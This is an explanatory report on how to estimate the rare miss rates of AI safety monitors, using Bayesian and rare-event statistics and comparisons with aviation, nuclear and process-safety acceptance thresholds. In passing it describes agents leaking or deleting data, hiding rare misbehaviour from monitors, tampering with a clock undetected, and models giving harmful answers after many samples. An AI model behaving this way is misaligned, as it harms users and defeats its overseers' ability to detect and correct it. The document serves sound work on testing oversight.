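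Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, called Kalra and Paddock's calculations silly because they assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use in the first place, which has to be decided before a large fleet has a record. Similarly, aviation regulators have to decide whether a new type of airliner will be safe, even though they know that most airliners have been.

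An operator of AI agents can run a new monitor alongside its existing safeguards and collect evidence before relaxing any of them. This works well for common kinds of harm, but the rarest kinds may not occur during the trial.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculations so far use only the test results. Strigini and others argue that nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, and that the assessment should use those reasons. Doing so is difficult because Bayesian statistics normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify so much detail.

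Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed, requires much less from the assessor. An assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at or below this goal." Many complete sets of probabilities fit that statement. The method finds the one that least supports the claim the assessor wants to make.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at or below the goal ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n trials without failure, the least favourable assumption is that a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just worse than p. Bayes' theorem then gives

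confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues used this to repeat Kalra and Paddock's calculation. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million under Kalra and Paddock's method. But an assessor who starts only 10% confident that the cars are 100 times safer needs 476 million miles.

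The same formula works for a monitor. Suppose the goal is a miss rate of 0.01% and the company wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%:

| Prior confidence in the 0.01% goal | Harmful cases needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The rule of three needed 2,995 cases, so a strong prior saves nearly three-quarters of the testing. But the 95% means different things in the two methods. In the Bayesian version, it is the assessor's probability that the monitor is good enough. In the rule of three, it means a monitor with a miss rate of 0.1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time.

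The method protects against unjustified detail in the prior, but it cannot correct an overconfident starting claim. Suppose the assessor starts with 90% confidence when the evidence justifies only 50%. After 830 clean cases, the formula gives 95% confidence, but starting from 50% it would give only 68%. If the evidence justifies only 10% at the start, the result should be 19%.

This method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however many clean cases there are. An assessor who has a view only about a miss rate of 0.01% cannot use it to claim 0.001%, even after a million clean cases.

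A single miss can permanently reduce an assessor's confidence that a monitor is good to zero, however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad showed this for an assessor who believes that a monitor must make some errors but cannot rule out that a good one makes only false alarms. On the least favourable assumption, every good monitor makes only false alarms, so one miss proves that this one isn't good. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error, confidence can recover, but in one example this took about 1,000 times as many successes as when the two types were analysed together.

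When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some chance that test results were not independent, so that one result affected the next, confidence at first rose with the number of successes but eventually fell towards zero. A very long run without failure could mean that the system is good, or that conditions have been easy for a long time. In Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), consecutive failures required more further testing than the same number spread out.

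Developers often change their monitors, and each change can require more testing. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death before its developer replaced the software. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles without a death. One who is only 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than the original version needed, because the strong prior confidence applied only to the old software.

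So the method depends on good reasons for the prior. In Zhao and colleagues' example, engineers could get these by verifying a simple backup system with conventional methods. An AI monitor is usually a neural network, which nobody can verify that way.

A developer could point to its earlier monitors instead. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, an observer who began with no knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). A 90% chance that the next monitor meets the 0.01% goal therefore requires eight earlier monitors that all met it. But showing that they did would have taken about 30,000 harmful cases without a miss for each monitor, or 240,000 in all, to reduce the testing of the ninth by about 2,200 cases.

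## Estimating events too rare to appear in tests

Random testing needs many cases because the monitor easily catches nearly all of them. Statisticians have three ways to learn more from each test. Importance sampling makes the rare event more common during testing, then corrects the estimate for that change. Splitting reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the worst cases observed and extends it to estimate how likely worse ones are.

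AI researchers have mostly used these methods to measure how often a language model misbehaves, rather than how often a monitor misses the misbehaviour.

### Importance sampling

Suppose an AI agent does something harmful in one of every 10,000 sessions. In every 100,000 sessions, it leaks data in two and deletes data in eight. A test of 500 ordinary sessions has a 95% chance of including no harmful sessions.

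The tester therefore runs an altered agent that leaks data in 10% of sessions and deletes it in 40%. Half the sessions are now harmful, so the tester has to scale each one down. Let p(x) be the probability that the original agent produces session x, q(x) the probability that the altered one does, and h(x) equal 1 if the session is harmful and 0 if it isn't. With n sessions from the altered agent, the estimate is

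(1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p/q is the session's weight. The weight is 0.0002 for both a leak (0.00002/0.1) and a deletion (0.00008/0.4). About 250 of 500 sessions will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000. Its typical error is about 4.5%. Ordinary testing would need about 5 million sessions to match that error.

The estimate is right on average as long as the altered agent can produce every harmful session that the original can.

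*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how often a random input makes a model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. Wu and Hilton first measured the true probabilities in three small language models by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, gave the best estimates.

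If the search finds no such input, however, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to work out by treating the hashes as random.

They also tested a method that doesn't need to find a failure. It splits the model's internal activations on each random input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion combinations. This assumes that the two parts are independent. The method beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for more work on methods of this kind, because there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

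### Harmful answers that appear once in thousands of tries

A chatbot that refuses a request once may answer it on another try, because its output is partly random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained models. They first collected one answer per request, generated by always picking the most likely next token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

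| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged whether each answer was harmful, and even a very good judge will make mistakes on this many answers. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers on average, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. But the same judge found a harmful answer to only 17.9% of the requests sent to Olmo-3-7B, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

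Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made an altered version of each model, adding a vector to its internal activations to make refusals less likely. To keep the altered model from drifting too far from the original, they could blend the two or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. With importance sampling, they then matched the 10,000-answer results using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

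The comparison is weak evidence about rarer events. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a reference set of 10,000 answers will contain no harmful ones 37% of the time, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests whose reference set had none. One of their estimates for Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling.

They also had a model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make it more likely to get a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be of little use in predicting how the model will respond when the next user words the request differently.

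### When the weights go wrong

In the example with leaks and deletions, the altered agent made both kinds of harm more common by the same factor. Suppose instead that it leaks data in half its sessions but deletes data in only one in 100,000, less often than the original agent does. Leaks now have a weight of 0.00004 and deletions a weight of 8.

| Result of a 500-session test | How often it happens | Estimate |
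|---|---|---|
| No deletions | 99.5% of tests | 0.00002, five times too low |
| One deletion | 0.5% of tests | 0.016, about 160 times too high |

The average over many tests is still correct, but a tester who runs only one test will almost certainly get an estimate that is one fifth of the true value.

A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each harmful session. It is 250 for 250 equal weights and falls to about 1 if one weight dominates. In this example, the effective sample size looks perfect in 99.5% of tests because it uses only the sessions that appeared.

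Long outputs make weights less stable because an output's weight is the product of the ratios at all its tokens, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of about 130. They trained an altered model to produce the event often, limited how far it could depart from the original, and adjusted that limit according to the effective sample size. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, a small and old model, 128 samples per estimate were enough after training. But on average, the range that covered 95% of repeated estimates still extended to a factor of about 16 from the truth.

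Another protection is the defensive mixture, which DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, describes in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. A defensive mixture takes some test cases from the altered distribution and the rest from the ordinary one. If half come from each, no weight can exceed 2. In the example, a single deletion would then make the estimate about 36 times too high instead of 160. About 98% of tests would still contain no deletions, so the estimate would usually still be too low.

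Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, use extrapolation instead of weights. They blend a model with a version that has had its refusals removed, measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. They tested this on requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. The method matched ordinary sampling at predicting which of these requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries, and it used up to 30 times fewer samples. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which measures how well the method ranks requests but not whether its probabilities are accurate.

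A reader's comment on their post shows how the blend can mislead. Suppose the original model calls the user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million, but the altered model only ever says "numbskull". The extrapolation would predict one insult in a million answers, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare event F into a chain of less rare ones, each contained in the one before:

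Pr(F) = Pr(F₁) × Pr(F₂ | F₁) × … × Pr(F | Fₘ₋₁).

The tester runs, for example, 1,000 random cases and keeps the worst 100. The tester then makes small random changes to these to produce new cases, rejecting any that are less bad than the mildest of the 100, until there are 1,000 again. The changes follow rules that keep the sample representative of all ordinary cases at least that bad. The tester keeps the worst 100 again and repeats these steps until the rare event is common in the sample.

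Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting in a system called RARETRAP. They estimated how often a prompt makes a model produce an extremely long response, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the chain was:

| Stage | Length reached | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
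| 1 | 878 tokens | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| 3 | 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| 4 | 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.0335%, or about one prompt in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 runs. Ordinary sampling would have produced about one such response in the same number of runs. RARETRAP needs only the model's responses, so it works on closed models that outsiders can't inspect.

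The estimate depends heavily on where the prompts come from. RARETRAP turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using a "surrogate" model's internal representations of tokens. Changing the surrogate changes which strings are likely. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the chance of a 20,000-token response was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. For Mistral 7B, the same change raised the chance from 1.9% to 9.0%.

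Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models on the same prompts, not for estimating how often the behaviour happens in real use. They checked splitting against ordinary sampling in four cases and the results agreed, but they did not validate splitting for much rarer events.

Splitting also needs a score that shows how close each case came to the event. Response length works well because every response has a length. But whether an agent deleted important data is a yes-or-no result, and Yang and colleagues note that such a result doesn't show which of the harmless cases came closest.

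Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, learned such a score for jailbreaks. They measured how closely the internal state of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, when it reads a conversation, resembles its state on known jailbreaks. A high score is only a stand-in for a real jailbreak, so they corrected the result:

Pr(jailbreak) = Pr(high score) × precision / recall.

Here a high score counts as an alarm, and recall is the alarm's detection rate. The estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the real accuracy is unknown. The correction also needs labelled jailbreaks that the score ranks as safe, which are the hardest to find.

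*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a model's internal state partway through an answer to estimate which unfinished answers are most likely to end in the rare event. It then uses more of its samples to continue those answers.

Some estimation methods tend to underestimate and others to overestimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared splitting with Wu and Hilton's recombination method. Splitting often did better when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An operator deciding whether to relax another safeguard has good reason to prefer an estimate that errs on the high side.

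### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A test can contain no failures and still show how close the system came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query an elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. They convert this into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then far enough into the tail

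log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n is then expected to score above −(log n + b)/a, and converting that score back to an elicitation probability gives a forecast of the worst one among n queries.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the worst has 0.1%. A line through just those two points gives:

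| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |

If the worst query in the test had been at 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the last forecast would be 5.9%. Using ten points makes the line steadier, but the highest scores in any test depend partly on luck.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For most of this work, the harmful behaviour was one specific sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. They compared the straight-line method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell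 curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

| | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Typical factor | about 50 | about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight line was clearly better, especially for avoiding false reassurance, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 50. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Using 1,000 test queries instead of 100 cut the average error by a factor of about 5.

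Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that was closer to what an operator wants to know. They sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude).

The test queries and the later ones came from the same source in all these experiments. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts of the highest chance among 2,050 others was about 60 times too low, even though the second set was only eight times bigger.

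Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out where the errors come from. With ten points, random noise usually pushes the forecast too high, which fits the 34% figure above. If the true tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the later queries include a rare, dangerous kind absent from the test, the forecast will be too low, and fitting the line more carefully won't correct it.

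### Estimating a monitor's misses

For a monitor, the rare event is a harmful session that raises no alarm. Importance sampling needs the fewest changes. The tester runs the altered agent, has each session labelled as harmful or harmless, and records which ones the monitor flags. If w is a session's weight, h is 1 for a harmful session, and u is 1 when the monitor raises no alarm, then

miss rate ≈ Σ w h u / Σ w h.

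In the first example, all 250 harmful sessions had the same weight. If the monitor missed 10 of them, its estimated miss rate would be 4%, and about four in every million of the original agent's sessions would be harmful and undetected.

This estimate could easily be too optimistic. An agent altered to misbehave often may do so openly, while the original would hide its rare misbehavior. The weights can't correct for concealed sessions that never appear in the test. The tester also needs to know how likely the original agent was to produce each session. Outsiders usually can't calculate this for a closed model, and nobody can for a human attacker.

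Splitting and extrapolation need a measure of how close each harmful case came to escaping detection. The natural choice is the gap between the monitor's score and its alarm threshold. Suppose a monitor scores sessions from 0 to 100 and flags everything above 50. In a test on 1,000 harmful sessions, it catches all of them, but 100 score below 80 and 10 score below 70. If the share keeps falling tenfold for every 10 points, about 0.01% of harmful sessions will score below 50. By the rule of three, the test alone supports only an upper bound of 0.3% on the miss rate. The extrapolated rate is 30 times lower, but that depends entirely on the assumption that the share keeps falling at the same rate down to the threshold.

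The line won't stay straight if the monitor has a blind spot. METR's example of an agent that tampered with the clock scored 0, so it wasn't the kind of near miss that shows up as low but passing scores on similar cases. Monitor B, which always missed one of 100 kinds of harm, could score every session of the other 99 kinds at 100. Unless the test included the kind it misses, the scores would show no sign of the problem.

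Many AI monitors also use only a few distinct scores, as METR's did, and ties make it hard to choose the intermediate steps for splitting. If the monitor is a language model whose answers can vary between readings, the tester could have it read each harmful session 100 times and count the misses. This gives a miss probability for each session, which the tester can use in the same way that Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability.

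Accurate labels matter even more here than in ordinary testing, because splitting keeps selecting the lowest-scoring sessions. Suppose 1% of the sessions labelled harmful are really harmless, and the monitor correctly gives all of them very low scores. They will make up about 10% of the lowest-scoring tenth and nearly all of the lowest-scoring hundredth, so by the second stage the tester would mostly be studying labelling mistakes. The random changes can also turn a harmful session into a harmless one, which correctly lowers its score, so someone has to relabel the sessions at every stage.

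Monitors can be tested more safely than the models they watch. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. Testers can run a monitor on recorded or simulated sessions, where a miss harms nobody.

### Searching real traffic for misses

Generated test sessions may differ from the ones an operator's agents produce. The operator can avoid this problem by looking for misses among real sessions that raised no alarm, but random checks are unlikely to find any when harm is rare. In 100 days, the company in the running example has about 99 million unflagged sessions, of which about 50 are harmful. If people checked 10,000 unflagged sessions at random, they would almost certainly find no harmful ones.

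Online platforms have a similar problem when they try to estimate how many rule-breaking comments their moderation misses. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratified sampling. A classifier sorts the comments into groups by score, and people check a random sample from each group and scale up the results. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people decide which comments break the rules. This assumes that people judge the comments correctly, but reviewers often make mistakes when the cases they are looking for are rare.

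Suppose the company uses a second model to rank its unflagged sessions, and 40 of the 50 misses are in the top 10,000. Reviewers check 2,500 of those and 7,500 of the rest:

| Group | Sessions | Misses | Checked | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 10,000 | 40 | 2,500 | 10 found, so about 40 estimated |
| All others | 99 million | 10 | 7,500 | 0 found, so 0 estimated |

The estimate is usually 40 misses, which is close to the truth. But in about one test in 1,300, the sample would include one of the other 10. That single case would represent about 13,000 sessions, so the estimate would jump to more than 13,000 misses. Very large weights cause the same instability in importance sampling, which *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes as generally the better method for reducing sampling error.

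The company also can't be confident that the larger group is safe. Finding no misses in 7,500 sessions gives an upper bound of about 40,000 misses in the whole group. So this search can find failures for developers to fix and show that a monitor is worse than its operator thought. To show that few misses remain, the company would need strong evidence that the second model rarely overlooks the same sessions as the first.

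Estimates from real traffic also describe only the period when the traffic was collected. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kinds of queries users send, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt. This search would probably miss a new trick that the second model also ranked low.

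## How safety-critical industries set acceptance thresholds

Aircraft makers, chemical plants and nuclear regulators have long had to accept safety systems without seeing their rarest failures in a test. Their best-known thresholds are averages, although people often say that these industries judge by the worst case. The industries set much stricter average limits for worse outcomes, and they add design rules that apply however good the average is. Of the fields below, only banking uses a tail measure as its main number.

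### Process safety

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand, which is the process engineer's version of a miss rate. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training workshop from an industry group, gives the bands:

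| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Engineers find the level they need by working backwards from the accident frequency they will tolerate. If demands on the system are brief, then

accident frequency = demand rate × probability of failure on demand.

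Suppose the tolerable rate of burst vessels at a plant is one in 10,000 years. A stuck control valve and a faulty pump each cause excess pressure once every 10 years on average. An operator responding to an alarm fails to correct the problem one time in ten, which HSE gives as the typical assumption for a well-designed system. Together, the two faults produce 0.2 demands a year, of which 0.02 a year reach the shutdown system. The shutdown system can therefore fail on no more than 0.0001/0.02, or 0.5%, of the demands that reach it, which is level 2.

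The failure probability that an engineer can accept in a safety system depends on whether the engineer adds up the causes of an accident. In a paper for a chemical engineering conference, Chambers compares analysing one initiating event at a time with analysing several together. If a vessel can burst from either of two causes, and each cause alone would allow a failure probability of 1%, the system seems to need only safety integrity level 1. But with both causes present, a system that just met that figure would let the vessel burst once in 5,000 years, twice as often as the plant will tolerate. An AI company could make the same mistake by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm and never adding them up.

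The calculated failure probability also depends heavily on assumptions about shared failures and testing. The 61508 Association works through an example system that includes two valves, either of which can stop the flow. At the failure rates it uses, one valve would fail on about 0.95% of demands. If the two valves failed independently, both would fail on about 0.012% of demands. But the example assumes that 10% of failures affect both valves at once, which raises the figure to 0.105%, almost nine times as high.

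With a larger allowance for failures shared between the sensors, the whole system reduces risk by a factor of 717 if annual tests find every hidden fault. The valve test in the example finds only 85% of hidden valve faults because it doesn't check for internal leaks. This gap and similar ones in the other tests lower the factor to 295. Both results are within level 2, but a plant that needed a factor of 500 would have accepted the system only on the first calculation.

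Partly because such calculations are uncertain, IEC 61508 adds a rule about spare parts. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter from Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, explains that the rule limits the designer's freedom to choose hardware on the basis of calculated probabilities alone. The rule uses the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that either leave the plant safe or trigger an automatic warning. When this is between 60% and 90%, the highest level a designer can claim is:

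| Failures the subsystem can tolerate | Simple, well-understood parts | Complex or less proven parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| One | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Two | Level 4 | Level 3 |

A smart sensor usually counts as complex. If its safe failure fraction is 85%, a designer who needs safety integrity level 2 has to install at least one spare, even if a single sensor's calculated failure probability is low enough.

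None of these numbers covers design mistakes, including software bugs. For those, the standard sets requirements on how engineers design, produce and test the system, and suppliers must provide more detailed evidence for a higher level.

### Aviation

In the United States, aircraft manufacturers have to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on system failures in airliners, sorts them by severity:

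| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The failure probabilities used in aircraft regulation are averages over an aircraft's whole life. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* explains the calculation, which averages the probability of the failure on each flight over all flights and divides the result by the average flight length.

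The scale works much like an average weighted by harm. If a hazardous failure kills one person and a catastrophic one kills 200, the highest permitted rates allow 0.1 expected deaths per million flight hours from hazardous failures and 0.2 from catastrophic ones. The catastrophic limit is 100 times lower mainly because the harm is so much greater, and it does not make the expected harm from the worst failures much lower than from lesser ones.

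The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure of an aircraft system came from the certification of Concorde. British regulators wanted the combined probability of all such failures to be at most one in 10 million per flight hour. Analysing every hazard to check this total was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 such failures and divided the total equally among them. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have had acceptable safety records, but warns that it is not a goal for the accident rate. It also says that a calculation is not enough by itself if experience shows that the failure can happen.

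A separate rule bans designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic. The designer must assume that each part will fail on some flight, however unlikely, and show that the aircraft would survive. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that nobody expects it to happen. Multiple failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two computers with the same fault would not satisfy the rule.

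The guidance also limits how often a system and the alarm that monitors it may fail together. When an unannounced failure would be catastrophic, the limit is once in a billion flight hours. Suppose the system fails once in a million hours and the alarm fails independently. The alarm can then miss up to one in 1,000 failures. If the system failed ten times as often, the alarm could miss only one in 10,000. The acceptance threshold for a monitor therefore depends on how often the system it watches fails.

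Aviation and process safety make different assumptions about whether a person will respond correctly to an alarm. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. A manufacturer has to verify that pilots will recognise the warning and can act in time without too much work, and may then assume that they will respond correctly. Process engineers typically assume that the person will fail one time in ten. Under that assumption, a monitor with a 1% miss rate and a human reviewer would together fail 10.9% of the time. Given the studies of alarm fatigue, the process engineers' assumption is the safer one for AI monitors.

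### Average risk and the risk on one flight

An average over all flights can hide a few very dangerous ones. In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a control valve for a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a short circuit then combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser in flight, and the crash killed 223 people.

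The FAA calls the usual measure "average risk" and the risk in such a situation "specific risk". FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final version of the rule, limits both. It applies three extra conditions to any catastrophe that takes only two failures, if either could stay hidden for more than one flight:

1. It must be impractical to add more fault tolerance.
2. Once one hidden failure has occurred, the average probability of catastrophe from further failures must be no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour.
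3. The hidden failures that could combine with any one further failure must have a total probability of no more than one in 1,000.

Two invented cases in the FAA's guidance show why the average isn't enough. Both assume a flight of 2.5 hours:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the hidden fault is present | 1 in 250 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of the second failure, per flight hour | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
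| Chance of both on one flight | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2 billion |
| Why it fails | The hidden fault is too common | The second failure is too likely |

Each case, taken alone, meets the average limit of one in a billion per flight hour. But in the second case, a flight that already has the hidden fault is 100,000 times as dangerous as the average.

AI monitors can have hidden faults too. Suppose the company's monitor silently stops working on one day in 1,000. Its average miss rate rises only from 5% to about 5.1%, but on that day it misses all 10 harmful sessions. The fault would barely count against a limit on the average, but a limit on specific risk would require the company to consider what happens on the day the monitor is off.

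The new rule is still far from a worst-case standard, because it permits a flight with a hidden fault to have 10,000 times the risk allowed on average. The FAA had proposed a stricter rule that applied the one in 1,000 limit to every hidden failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, unless the manufacturer showed that this was impractical. The avionics company Garmin objected that the limit would apply even if three or four other things also had to go wrong, and the FAA moved this requirement from the rule to the guidance.

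### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulation comes closest to planning for the worst case. A reactor's designer must show that the safety systems can handle a list of design-basis accidents, which in the United States includes a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. The calculated temperature of the fuel's metal casing must stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C), among other limits. Under the single-failure criterion, the safety systems must also work if any one of their components fails at the same time.

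This is a design rule with no probability attached to the accident. But it covers only the accidents that someone chose to list, and only one extra failure. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor's core partly melted, although the initial leak was much smaller than the pipe break that designers had concentrated on. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at once.

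Regulators also set acceptance thresholds as probabilities. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for an average person living near a plant. In practice, it also uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Both are averages. A fleet of 100 reactors that exactly met the benchmark would average one such accident per century.

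The design rule requires the plant to withstand a severe accident, without anyone having to estimate how likely that accident is. But the probability calculation can show that several smaller faults are a greater danger than the large one on the list.

### Medicine

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Before their trial of the system in primary care clinics, Abràmoff and colleagues set performance goals of at least 85% sensitivity and at least 82.5% specificity. Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate, so the specificity goal allowed the system to flag up to 17.5% of people without the disease.

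The trial enrolled 900 people and analysed 819. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, both above the goals. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could have been a little below the 85% goal.

These figures are averages, and the system missed about one case in eight. That can still be acceptable in screening because the disease usually develops slowly, patients can return for another test, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination. If the errors in two tests were independent, the chance of missing the same patient twice would be about 1.6%, though in practice it would probably be higher.

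Setting the goals in advance stops a developer from choosing whichever threshold makes the results look best, but it doesn't protect a small group of patients for whom the system works badly.

### Finance

Banks have to hold capital against losses on their trading. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulators, used to base the amount on value at risk at the 99% level, the loss that a bank should exceed only 1% of the time. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Committee decided that this measure did not capture tail risk. In 2012 it proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst part of the distribution, and it adopted the change in 2016.

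Suppose a trade has a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% value at risk is zero because the chance of a loss is below 1%. The new measure, expected shortfall, averages over the worst 2.5% of outcomes and gives 0.9/2.5 × $1 billion, or $360 million.

Regulators lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5% to keep the two measures similar for ordinary risks. If losses follow a bell curve, value at risk at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34. With a heavier tail, expected shortfall is larger, by about 11% for a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of extreme market movements. Regulators also require banks to calculate expected shortfall for a period of severe market stress, because data from calm years would understate the tail.

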